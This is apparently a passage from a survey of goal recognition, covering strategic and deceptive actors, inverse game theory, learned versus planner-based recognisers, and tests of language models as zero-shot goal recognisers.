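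Whether the actor is rational is a separate assumption, and researchers define "rational" differently. Some use it for an actor who always takes a lowest-cost plan, others for one who prefers lower-cost plans but may not choose the best. Both groups usually measure cost by the observer's model rather than the actor's own. For example, if an actor on the grid in the running example steps left on its way to A5 to mislead a guard, it wastes two moves by the observer's model. But the detour may be the actor's best choice if it expects the guard to react. An observer who allows for mistakes will then treat the deliberate detour as a mistake.

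The table places the main methods by what they require of the actor.

| Method | Actor's attitude to the observer | How the actor chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Planner-based recognition, inverse planning | Indifferent | Low-cost plans, perhaps with mistakes |
| Goal recognition design | Any, within a cost limit | Any plan close enough to the cheapest |
| ER-UMD | Shares the designer's reward | Best plan in the changed environment |
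| Network interdiction | Avoids delays but ignores what its route reveals | Shortest remaining route |
| PRESAGE | Hostile, and acts as if the observer knew its goal | Equilibrium strategy |
| Stochastic games with a hidden goal | Hostile, and hides its goal | Equilibrium strategy |
| IRL and imitation | The same as in the records | As in the records |
| One policy per goal by reinforcement learning | Indifferent | Like the trained agent |
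| Training for readable behaviour | Cooperative | Weighs reward against clarity |

Masters and Vered count goal recognition design among the methods that don't need the keyhole assumption, since worst-case distinctiveness also covers an actor that is deliberately ambiguous within the cost limit. Their survey doesn't cover ER-UMD because it doesn't perform recognition.

The entry for IRL and imitation doesn't show that a learned policy can go out of date when the observer changes its behavior. If smugglers in the records were avoiding last year's patrols, a learner will reproduce their evasive routes without any model of why they took them. When the patrols move, the smugglers will change their routes, but the policy will keep predicting the old ones.

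### The price of a wrong assumption

The two-route game shows what an observer can lose. As before, q = 10, d = 1 and the targets X and Y are equally likely. The direct route takes three steps and reveals the target on the first step, while the shared route takes four steps and hides the target until the last. The observer gains 1 point per step and another 10 points if it protects the right target.

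An unaware actor takes the direct route because it is shorter. A strategic actor knows how the observer chooses and takes whichever route gives the observer less. Compare an observer who protects each target half the time while unsure with one who always guesses X while unsure:

| | Direct route | Shared route |
|---|---|---|
| **Even mix, either target** | 6 + 11 + 11 = 28 | 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24 |
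| **Always guesses X, target is X** | 11 + 11 + 11 = 33 | 11 + 11 + 11 + 11 = 44 |
| **Always guesses X, target is Y** | 1 + 11 + 11 = 23 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

Against an unaware actor, the observer who guesses X gains 33 or 23, for an average of 28, the same as the even mix. Against a strategic actor, the even mix gains 24, while guessing X gains an average of 18.5. Guessing X gains 33 if the target is X, because the actor then takes the direct route, but only 4 if the target is Y.

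Always guessing X looks harmless to an observer who believes that the actor is unaware. The shared route is equally inefficient for both targets, so the posterior stays at 1/2 and every way of breaking the tie seems equally good. This is true against unaware actors, so testing on them would not expose the weakness of always guessing X.

The strategic actor needs to know which target the observer favours. If it took the shared route for both targets, an observer who guesses X would gain either 44 or 4, an average of 24, which is the same as with the even mix.

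Mixing does not hurt the observer against the unaware actor here because the targets are equally likely. If X instead has a probability of 0.6, an observer who protects X on the first step is right 60% of the time, while one who mixes evenly is right half the time. The even mix therefore does 1 point worse against an unaware actor. The table adds a third observer, who protects X on the first step and then, if the actor takes the shared route, protects X with probability 0.63 on each later step.

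| Observer while unsure | Unaware, X at 0.5 | Strategic, X at 0.5 | Unaware, X at 0.6 | Strategic, X at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 28 | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Always guesses X | 28 | 18.5 | 29 | 21.4 |
| X first, then mixes | 28 | 24 | 29 | 25.8 |

The third observer does at least as well as the others in every column. It mixes only on the later steps of the shared route, where an unaware actor never goes, so mixing does not worsen its result against that actor.

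Protecting against a strategic actor can make an observer do worse against an unaware one. At the fork in the PRESAGE example, an actor heading for X earns 4 points on an unguarded left road and 2 on an unguarded right road, so an unaware actor always goes left. An observer who knows the actor's target and knows that it is unaware can guard the left road every time and hold it to 0. The equilibrium strategy, which protects against a strategic actor, guards the left road two-thirds of the time, so the unaware actor earns 4/3 on average. Whether the observer should accept that loss depends on how likely a strategic actor is.

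### Learning from players who respond to each other

Some researchers have tried to learn what strategic players want from data, instead of writing their payoffs by hand. Ordinary IRL treats everyone except the actor as part of the environment. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, consider this reasonable for a stock market with many traders, whose individual reactions largely cancel out. In a market with a few dominant traders, each of them has to consider what the others will do.

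Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, replaced reward with regret, the amount a player could have gained by choosing a different action while the others kept theirs. They don't assume that the players have reached an equilibrium, only that they prefer joint behaviour with less regret. The players may coordinate through a shared signal, such as a traffic light. Each player's payoff is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel, but the observer doesn't know the weights w. The predicted behaviour must therefore satisfy

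regret(predicted, w) ≤ regret(observed, w), for every possible w,

where "regret" is the most that any player could gain on average from a change of action. If the observed behaviour is a correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player gains on average by departing from what the signal recommends, the predicted behaviour is one too. Many patterns of behaviour meet this condition, and Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, as in maximum-entropy IRL. An outcome becomes less likely the more the players would regret it.

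The researchers tested the method on a simulated rush hour in which seven drivers each choose one of four routes, giving 16,384 possible outcomes. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations, while counting how often each outcome occurred needed about 10,000 observations to do better than the method. The learned model also transferred to changed games. After the researchers added a highway, its prediction error was 3.09, compared with 4.18 for a logistic model that ignored regret and about 2.7 for the true behaviour.

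The method identifies behaviour better than motives because, as in ordinary IRL, many different weights may explain the same behaviour. It also covers only games in which each player chooses once, so it can't follow an actor along a path.

Lin and colleagues extended the idea to two-player stochastic games. They derived the conditions that the payoffs must satisfy for five kinds of joint behaviour. In one, the players cooperate to maximise their total reward. In another, an adversarial equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its own strategy, and neither can be hurt by a change in the other's. The remaining three are a coordination equilibrium, which gives both players their best possible outcome, and the correlated and Nash equilibria with the highest total reward.

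On two small grid games, the recovered rewards were much closer to the true ones than those from ordinary IRL. For the Nash version on the first grid, the error was 0, compared with 0.27 for ordinary IRL. But the method takes the actor's attitude as an input. The observer has to know beforehand which of the five kinds of behaviour the players have agreed on, and Lin and colleagues state that it can't infer this from the players' actions.

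The method also requires both players' complete policies. When Lin and colleagues replaced the policies with random choices in one of the 72 states of the first grid, the error rose from 0 to 0.05, and with 15 states replaced it reached 0.12. The results also depended on prior knowledge. In a simplified soccer game against a player who knew the true rewards, a player using learned rewards won 25.3% of games and lost 24.8% with a detailed prior about where players score, but won none and lost 32.4% with the vaguest prior.

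### Players who make mistakes

Later work on inverse games, which infers players' payoffs from their choices, often uses a quantal response equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player is noisily rational, with 1/τ in place of β, and responds to the other's actual, noisy strategy. A larger τ makes players' choices more random. In a zero-sum game, the observer's payoff is the negative of the actor's.

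Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, use the fact that the logarithms of the probabilities turn this into linear equations for the payoffs. At the fork, with τ = 1, the actor goes left about 47% of the time and the observer guards left about 69% of the time. Let x be the value of the left road when unguarded and y that of the right road. The two equations are

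0.31x − 0.69y = log(0.47 / 0.53)

0.47x − 0.53y = log(0.69 / 0.31),

and their solution is close to the true values of 4 and 2.

With m actions for one player and n for the other, there are m + n − 2 equations, so the data can determine at most that many unknown weights. Liao and colleagues prove that the weights are unique exactly when enough of the equations are independent. The fork has only two equations for four payoffs, so the calculation works only because the analyst already knows that a guarded road earns nothing.

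Liao and colleagues take τ as known. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, point out that behaviour depends only on the ratio of the payoffs to τ. Payoffs of 8 and 4 with τ = 2 would produce the same percentages at the fork. A careless player with a lot at stake therefore looks the same as a careful one with little at stake. Virk and colleagues remove the ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the weights, then estimate both the weights and τ.

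In simulated games with ten actions per player and a true τ of 2, their method's weights were off by 0.12 on average. The older method's were off by 0.50 when it assumed τ = 1 and by 1.04 when it assumed τ = 4. These errors overstate how badly the older method predicts behaviour. Simply halving or doubling weights of total size 1 would cause errors of 0.5 and 1, so the relative weights were nearly right. Their method was also given the correct total size. Relative weights are usually enough for goal recognition if the actor stays equally careful, but an observer who wants to compare the actor's stakes with its own costs would also need the total size.

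Both methods assume that the players have reached equilibrium, are equally noisy and know the payoffs. In goal recognition, the observer doesn't know the actor's goal, so these methods could help estimate payoffs from past encounters but would not identify the goal in a new one.

*Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, 2026) comes closer to recognition during play. A robot estimates which objectives make other agents' movements most probable, assuming that everyone's movements form an equilibrium, and updates the estimate as it sees more. When several intentions remain possible, the robot can plan one common beginning and a separate continuation for each, based on an estimate of when it will know which is right. This lets it be less cautious than if it expected never to find out. However, the method allows for uncertainty about what the others want, not about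 whether their movements form an equilibrium. Shen and How went further in this respect by training their observer against actors with different degrees of deception.

### Data that would reveal a strategic actor

Records from a single, unchanging observer may not show whether the actor takes that observer into account. At the fork, going left 47% of the time fits both the equilibrium with payoffs of 4 and 2 and an unaware actor who prefers the right road by 0.12 points with τ = 1. The two models assign identical probabilities to left and right on every trip, so recording more trips won't distinguish them.

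The observer can distinguish a strategic actor from an unaware one by changing its own behaviour. Suppose it starts guarding each road half the time and the actor has learned of this. To a strategic actor, the left road is now worth 2 points on average and the right road 1, so a strategic actor should go left 73% of the time. An unaware actor still goes left 47% of the time. In 20 trips, the observer would expect about 15 left turns from a strategic actor and 9 from an unaware one.

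Natural variation can serve the same purpose. An extended version of *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2013) used human data, 2,205 observations over 15 years, to predict when six hotel chains would open or close hotels in 40 Texas counties. Compared with counting outcomes, a regret-based model reduced prediction error by 6.3%. Single-agent inverse control, which learns a reward without modelling the other players' choices, reduced it by 4.3%. The models were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, so the regret-based model's advantage came from predicting which one. This suggests that the chains responded to each other, although unrecorded local conditions could have produced some of the same pattern.

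In a second dataset, students repeatedly decided whether to enter a market that became less profitable as more of them entered. With expected payoff as the only feature, the model with regret predicted their choices better than logistic regression. The gap narrowed once Waugh and colleagues added summaries of earlier rounds, and logistic regression then did better when there was little training data. A model that includes enough history can apparently capture much of a strategic response without representing the game.

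If an actor may be hiding its goal, the most useful records would cover trips with and without an observer and include the target the actor finally reached. In the two-route game, a strategic actor takes the shared route when someone is guarding the targets and the direct route when it knows that nobody is. An actor that simply likes the shared route takes it whether or not the targets are guarded. The observer should choose the unguarded days at random, because if it chose only days when it expected no trouble, different actors might turn up on those days.

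A strategic actor could try to spoil the test by behaving as if it were unaware. In the two-route game it would then have to take the direct route on guarded days, losing 4 points per trip against an observer who mixes evenly. That might be worthwhile if the actor plans to exploit a naive observer later. The observer cannot make the comparison if an intruder comes only once, and records of earlier intruders help only if the new one knows about as much about the guards as they did.

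## Should the model of the actor be written or learned?

The observer needs a model of how an actor with each goal behaves, whatever it assumes about the actor's attitude. An expert can write down the rules of the environment and have a planner or game solver compute the behavior, or the observer can learn the model from records or in a simulator.

A written model needs no records and extends easily to new goals. An analyst can also check it to see why the observer chose one goal over another. A learned model can pick up habits no expert thought to include, and a trained network can answer in milliseconds.

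### What the observer can learn

Amado and colleagues define model-free goal recognition as recognition without access to a model of the environment and its dynamics. Of the 22 systems they classify, 14 are model-approximate, meaning they first build an approximate model, usually from data, and then reason with it. The other 8 are agnostic and infer a goal from observations without approximating the environment.

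The agnostic group includes both systems that learn how the actor behaves and systems that learn only to identify its goal, so it helps to distinguish three things an observer can learn: a model of the environment, a model of the actor, or a goal classifier.

Suppose an observer has records of passengers walking through an airport. It can use them to learn which doors and corridors connect, and then use a planner to find the best route to each gate. Alternatively, it can learn a policy for passengers heading to each gate, or train a classifier to predict the gate from the first few sightings. If a new gate opens, the planner can find routes to it at once, but the observer has no policy for it, and a classifier with one output per gate has no output for it. If passengers usually stop for coffee on the way, the policies and the classifier can reflect this, but the planner will still produce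 efficient routes that leave out the stop.

Learning the environment can also take a lot of data. According to Amado and colleagues, some systems that learn planning models from images need pictures of every possible transition. They also cite a comparison on financial tasks in which planning did better when a plan's steps could come in several orders, and learning did better when particular actions were correlated with particular goals. A planner can use its model to determine which steps can be swapped, whereas a learner may need examples of each order.

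Some learned models are easy to inspect. One system in the survey learns its classifier as a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that a person can read, and it performs about as well as a recurrent neural network.

### The first comparisons with neural networks

Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, compared neural networks with cost-based recognition in five simulated domains. The actors crossed maps from the video game StarCraft, attacked computer servers, prepared meals, spelled words with blocks or delivered packages. On the maps, they compared the networks with Masters and Sardina's method, which used stored route costs. In the other domains, they compared a network trained on 1,000 to 3,000 examples with Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method, which used an optimal planner.

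The best network on the maps took each map as an image and was more accurate than the stored-cost method. In the other domains, the network beat the planner in almost every test.

The conditions favoured the networks because the same generator produced the actors in the training data (80%) and the test data (20%). On the maps, the generator was a search program that made some random errors but still tended to choose the same one of several equally short routes. The networks could learn that preference, but a method based only on costs could not. Maynard and colleagues acknowledge this bias and reply that people also tend to take the same road when others are just as good. This is a reasonable argument for learning, but the experiment only shows that networks can learn the habits of a search program. The preference also didn't help much across maps, since a network trained on all the maps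 together did no better than chance early in a path.

The network's speed advantage depended on the method it was compared with. Masters and Sardina's method took 7 seconds to prepare the costs for a map and then 10 microseconds per answer, the same as the fastest network. In the other domains, the optimal planner took minutes and sometimes hours, while the network took about a millisecond. A short time limit therefore doesn't explain the planner's lower accuracy, but an optimal planner was an unusually slow choice. Maynard and colleagues assumed that a faster planner would still need several minutes per goal, although Ramírez and Geffner's planner had taken at most six seconds on an entire server-attack problem.

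### A network for a whole domain

Most of Maynard's networks could only choose among the goals they had trained on. Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, removed that restriction with GRNet, a recurrent network that has one output for every fact that could be part of a goal. If o<sub>f</sub> is the output for fact f, the score of a candidate goal is

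score(G) = Σ o<sub>f</sub>, summed over the facts f in G.

In one example, a goal is to have block C on B and F on C. After three observed actions, the outputs for these two facts are 1.000 and 0.017, which add up to a score of 1.017. A rival goal with two other facts scores 0.003. The observer can score a new goal without further training if the goal's facts appeared in the training data. One weakness is that longer goals have an advantage, because adding a fact to a goal can never lower its score.

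The researchers trained GRNet on six planning domains, with a separate network for each and 55,000 examples per domain from a planner called LPG. Half the test plans came from LPG and half from another planner, LAMA. They compared GRNet with a landmark-based recogniser, which has a written model but doesn't need to call a planner.

GRNet was more accurate than the landmark recogniser in all six domains. With 30% of the actions visible, GRNet averaged 65% and the landmark recogniser 49%. With 50% visible, the averages were 79% and 67%, and with 70% visible they were 88% and 83%. The scoring slightly favoured the landmark recogniser, which received full credit for any answer that included the true goal, even if the answer named several goals. GRNet also had less information, since it received only the names of the observed actions and not the initial state. It took an average of 0.06 seconds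 per problem, compared with 1.16 seconds for the landmark recogniser.

This is better evidence than the 2019 comparison because the results were similar whichever planner produced the test plans. But the network needed a lot of data. When Chiari and colleagues reduced the training set for one domain, satellite control, from 55,000 examples to 11,000, accuracy fell below 40% at every level of visibility. The landmark recogniser scored between 69% and 90% in that domain without training examples. Olivato, Chiari and colleagues (2025), in *Regularised Loss Function for Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, call the need for large training sets the main disadvantage of such networks compared with planning, and propose a regulariser to reduce that need.

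The training data were easy to produce in these experiments because a planner could generate them from a written model. Without such a model, an observer would have to collect thousands of real examples and find out the true goal in each. GRNet is therefore partly a way of doing the planning in advance, and its training data reflect the kinds of plans the planner tends to produce unless the observer replaces them with records of real actors.

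### Answers after every action

*Towards Efficient Online Goal Recognition through Deep Learning* (Serina, Chiari and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to an observer that updates its answer after each action. Its network, CLERNet, uses even more of the written model. During training, a program traces which actions make later ones possible and labels each action with the part of the goal it serves. When CLERNet makes a prediction, it also uses a list of facts that can't be true together. For example, once it predicts that block B will be on A, it stops counting earlier evidence that D will be on A.

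The main measure was the share of the recogniser's answers that were correct over the course of a plan. A second measure, convergence, counts only the unbroken run of correct answers at the end of the plan. If the answers for six actions are right, wrong, wrong, right, right, right, the two scores are 4/6 and 3/6. The table gives averages for six domains. The training plans came from LPG and the test plans from LAMA.

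| Recogniser | Correct answers | Convergence | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 52.9% | 51.1% | 920 ms |
| GRNet | 57.1% | 50.9% | 6 ms |
| CLERNet | 59.8% | 56.0% | 6 ms |

CLERNet's advantage in accuracy is moderate. The landmark recogniser was slightly better in the satellite domain and did best in two domains when only the first 10% of the plan was visible. CLERNet's advantage in speed is much larger. It took about an hour to train for each domain, excluding the time needed to generate the training plans, and the observer would save that hour back after about 3,900 answers, or roughly 200 plans of 20 actions.

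Serina and colleagues also compared CLERNet with GRAQL, which learns a Q-function for each goal. On ten problems with at most six blocks and four goals, GRAQL gave the correct answer 83% of the time and CLERNet 49%. With eight to eleven blocks and 20 goals, GRAQL took over an hour to learn the policies for each problem and never gave a correct answer, while CLERNet again scored 49%. The larger problems also contained inefficient plans, so size may not be the only reason GRAQL failed.

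### Unfamiliar plans and deceptive actors

Testing on a second planner is a weak test of how a recogniser handles new actors. According to *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, the planners behind the existing data sets, including LPG and LAMA, all use heuristic search. The researchers instead generated five plans for each goal and tested the landmark recogniser on all of them. With half the actions visible, its precision was 90% when it had to recognise at least one of the five plans, but 54% when it had to recognise all five. With 10% visible, the figures were 57% and 13%.

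The researchers attribute the decline to planner bias, but some of it comes from the stricter rule. A recogniser with an independent 80% chance of success on each plan would almost always recognise at least one, but would recognise all five only 33% of the time. The result still shows that success on one plan for a goal is poor evidence of success on the others. They did not test a trained network, so it is unclear which type of recogniser would lose more.

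In 2026, Serina and colleagues tested the landmark recogniser and CLERNet on deceptive actors. One kind of actor first went to a state about equally far from three candidate goals. Another first achieved a false goal that shared many landmarks with the true one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four domains with 350 problems each. The "with check" columns show the results after the researchers added a defence.

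| Actor | Landmarks | Landmarks with check | CLERNet | CLERNet with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not deceptive | 43.6 | 43.6 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| Goes to a middle state first | 28.8 | 33.8 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Achieves a false goal first | 11.1 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 19.6 |

The network kept its lead, but both recognisers did very badly against the second kind of actor. This actor would be difficult for any recogniser, because until it reaches the false goal it behaves like someone who wants that goal.

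The defence adds the number of steps taken so far to the estimated distance left to each goal. The sum stays constant if the actor heads efficiently for the goal. If it rises by a per step, the defence multiplies the goal's score by

1 − arctan(a) / (π/2).

On the running grid, each step away from a goal raises the sum by 2, so an actor who keeps moving away reduces that goal's score to 30% of its original value. This adjustment can expose a false goal once the actor has turned away from it, but before then it may lower the true goal's score. The distance estimates come from a written model, even when the original scores come from a network.

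These deceptive actors followed fixed rules and did not adapt to the recogniser. The experiment also did not include a game-theoretic recogniser, so it can't show whether modelling the actor's strategy would have helped more than the check.

### Language models as goal recognisers

Large language models are another way to avoid training for each domain, because they have already learned general patterns in how people pursue goals. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tests four models on 1,879 problems in four domains. Each model received a formal description of the domain, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, without any solved examples. It had to give every goal a probability and return the most likely goal, or goals if several tied.

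The table shows how often the answer included the true goal. Precision is lower when the answer also includes other goals, so an answer of four goals that includes the true one scores one quarter.

| Recogniser | True goal included, 10% of actions | Precision, 10% | True goal included, all actions | Precision, all actions | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 39.4% | 98.8% | 89.1% | 3 |
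| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 27.6% | 96.9% | 94.2% | 98–134 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 14.9% | 78.5% | 66.3% | 15–17 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 16.4% | 44.8% | 32.1% | 9–11 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 3.0% | 24.5% | 23.9% | 500–620 |

Given only 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS included the true goal more often than the landmark recogniser, mainly because it named almost five goals on average. Its result with all the actions is more impressive because it had the highest precision of any method. GPT-4o hardly improved with more evidence.

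The researchers conclude that the models differ in how well they combine evidence, but the amount of computation may also explain much of the difference. GPT-OSS produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200. The required answer, with a score for each of up to about 20 goals and an explanation, would use many of those 1,200 tokens, so GPT-5.4 probably did little reasoning before choosing the scores. The prompt also didn't mention that some actions might be missing. Qwen sometimes detected a gap, labelled the sequence impossible and gave no answer.

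Better prompts and longer reasoning might therefore raise the scores considerably, and stronger models than GPT-5.4 are now available. The test still shows a problem with relying on a model's own explanations, because GPT-4o's often contradicted its scores. In one case it wrote that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block, although several did. Reading such an explanation is not the same as inspecting a written model, where the analyst can see the rules that produced the answer.

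### Where the computation goes

Producing each answer is only part of the work a recogniser requires. The table divides the work of the main approaches into the three stages used by Shamir and colleagues. The times come from different problems and computers, so only large differences are meaningful. They exclude human work, such as writing a model or collecting records.

| Approach | Before the first actor | When someone adds a goal | For each answer |
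|---|---|---|---|
| Planner for each goal | Nothing | Nothing | Seconds to hours |
| Stored route costs | Seconds per map | Calculate costs for the new goal | Microseconds |
| Landmarks | Find landmarks for each goal | Find landmarks for the new goal | 1 to 3 seconds |
| GRNet or CLERNet | Generate plans; train for about an hour (CLERNet) | Nothing, if the facts are familiar | 6 to 60 milliseconds |
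| One learned policy per goal | Train every policy | Train another policy, in seconds to hours | Usually under 3 seconds |
| GRAML | Train base policies and a comparison network | Obtain an example path | 0.03 to 5 seconds |
| Game with a hidden goal | Solve the game | Solve the whole game again | Look up the strategy |
| Language model | Nothing for the particular domain | Nothing | Seconds to minutes |

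The time GRAML needs to add a new goal depends on where the example path comes from. Shamir and Mirsky found that a planner took an average of 75 seconds to produce a path.

Adding a goal takes extra work in a game with a hidden goal, because the observer has to divide its protection among more targets, which changes the best route to the old targets too. PRESAGE avoids this because its games are separate. With a planner or separate policies, the likelihoods for the old goals also stay the same.

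If a corridor closes, a planner can use the new map immediately, but the observer must recalculate stored costs and game strategies. A learned policy may keep predicting that people will use the closed corridor until the observer retrains it. In a stable building with many visitors, the observer can spread the effort of training over thousands of answers. For a single visit to an unfamiliar building, a planner is likely to take less work overall, even if each answer takes a minute.

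### The missing comparison

The actors in all these comparisons between written models and trained networks were programs, and no comparison included a game-theoretic recogniser. Since 2019, the networks have usually been compared with a landmark recogniser rather than one that calls a planner. Other experiments address some of these omissions. Elhadad and colleagues tested learned policies on inefficient simulated actors, and Kasumba and colleagues used human moves to redesign grids, but neither tested all three approaches on the same task.

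A fairer test would put people in one environment and give some of them a reason to hide their goals. The developers of each recogniser would get the same preparation time and records, and could use the records to write a model, estimate payoffs or train a network. The final test would use people who were not in those records. Halfway through, the researchers would add a goal and close a route, to measure how much work it takes to adapt each recogniser.

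Recorded paths would be enough to test recognisers on people who ignore the observer, but not on people who respond to it. In the two-route game, suppose the paths were recorded while the observer always guessed X when unsure. Strategic actors heading for X then took the direct route and those heading for Y took the shared one, so a learner would conclude that anyone on the shared route wants Y. If it guesses evenly on the first step and then follows this rule, it gains an average of 33.5 points on the recorded trips, compared with 26 for an observer who keeps guessing evenly. But live actors who know the rule switch to the shared route when heading for X. Against them, the learner gains only 18.5, compared with 24 for the observer who keeps guessing evenly.
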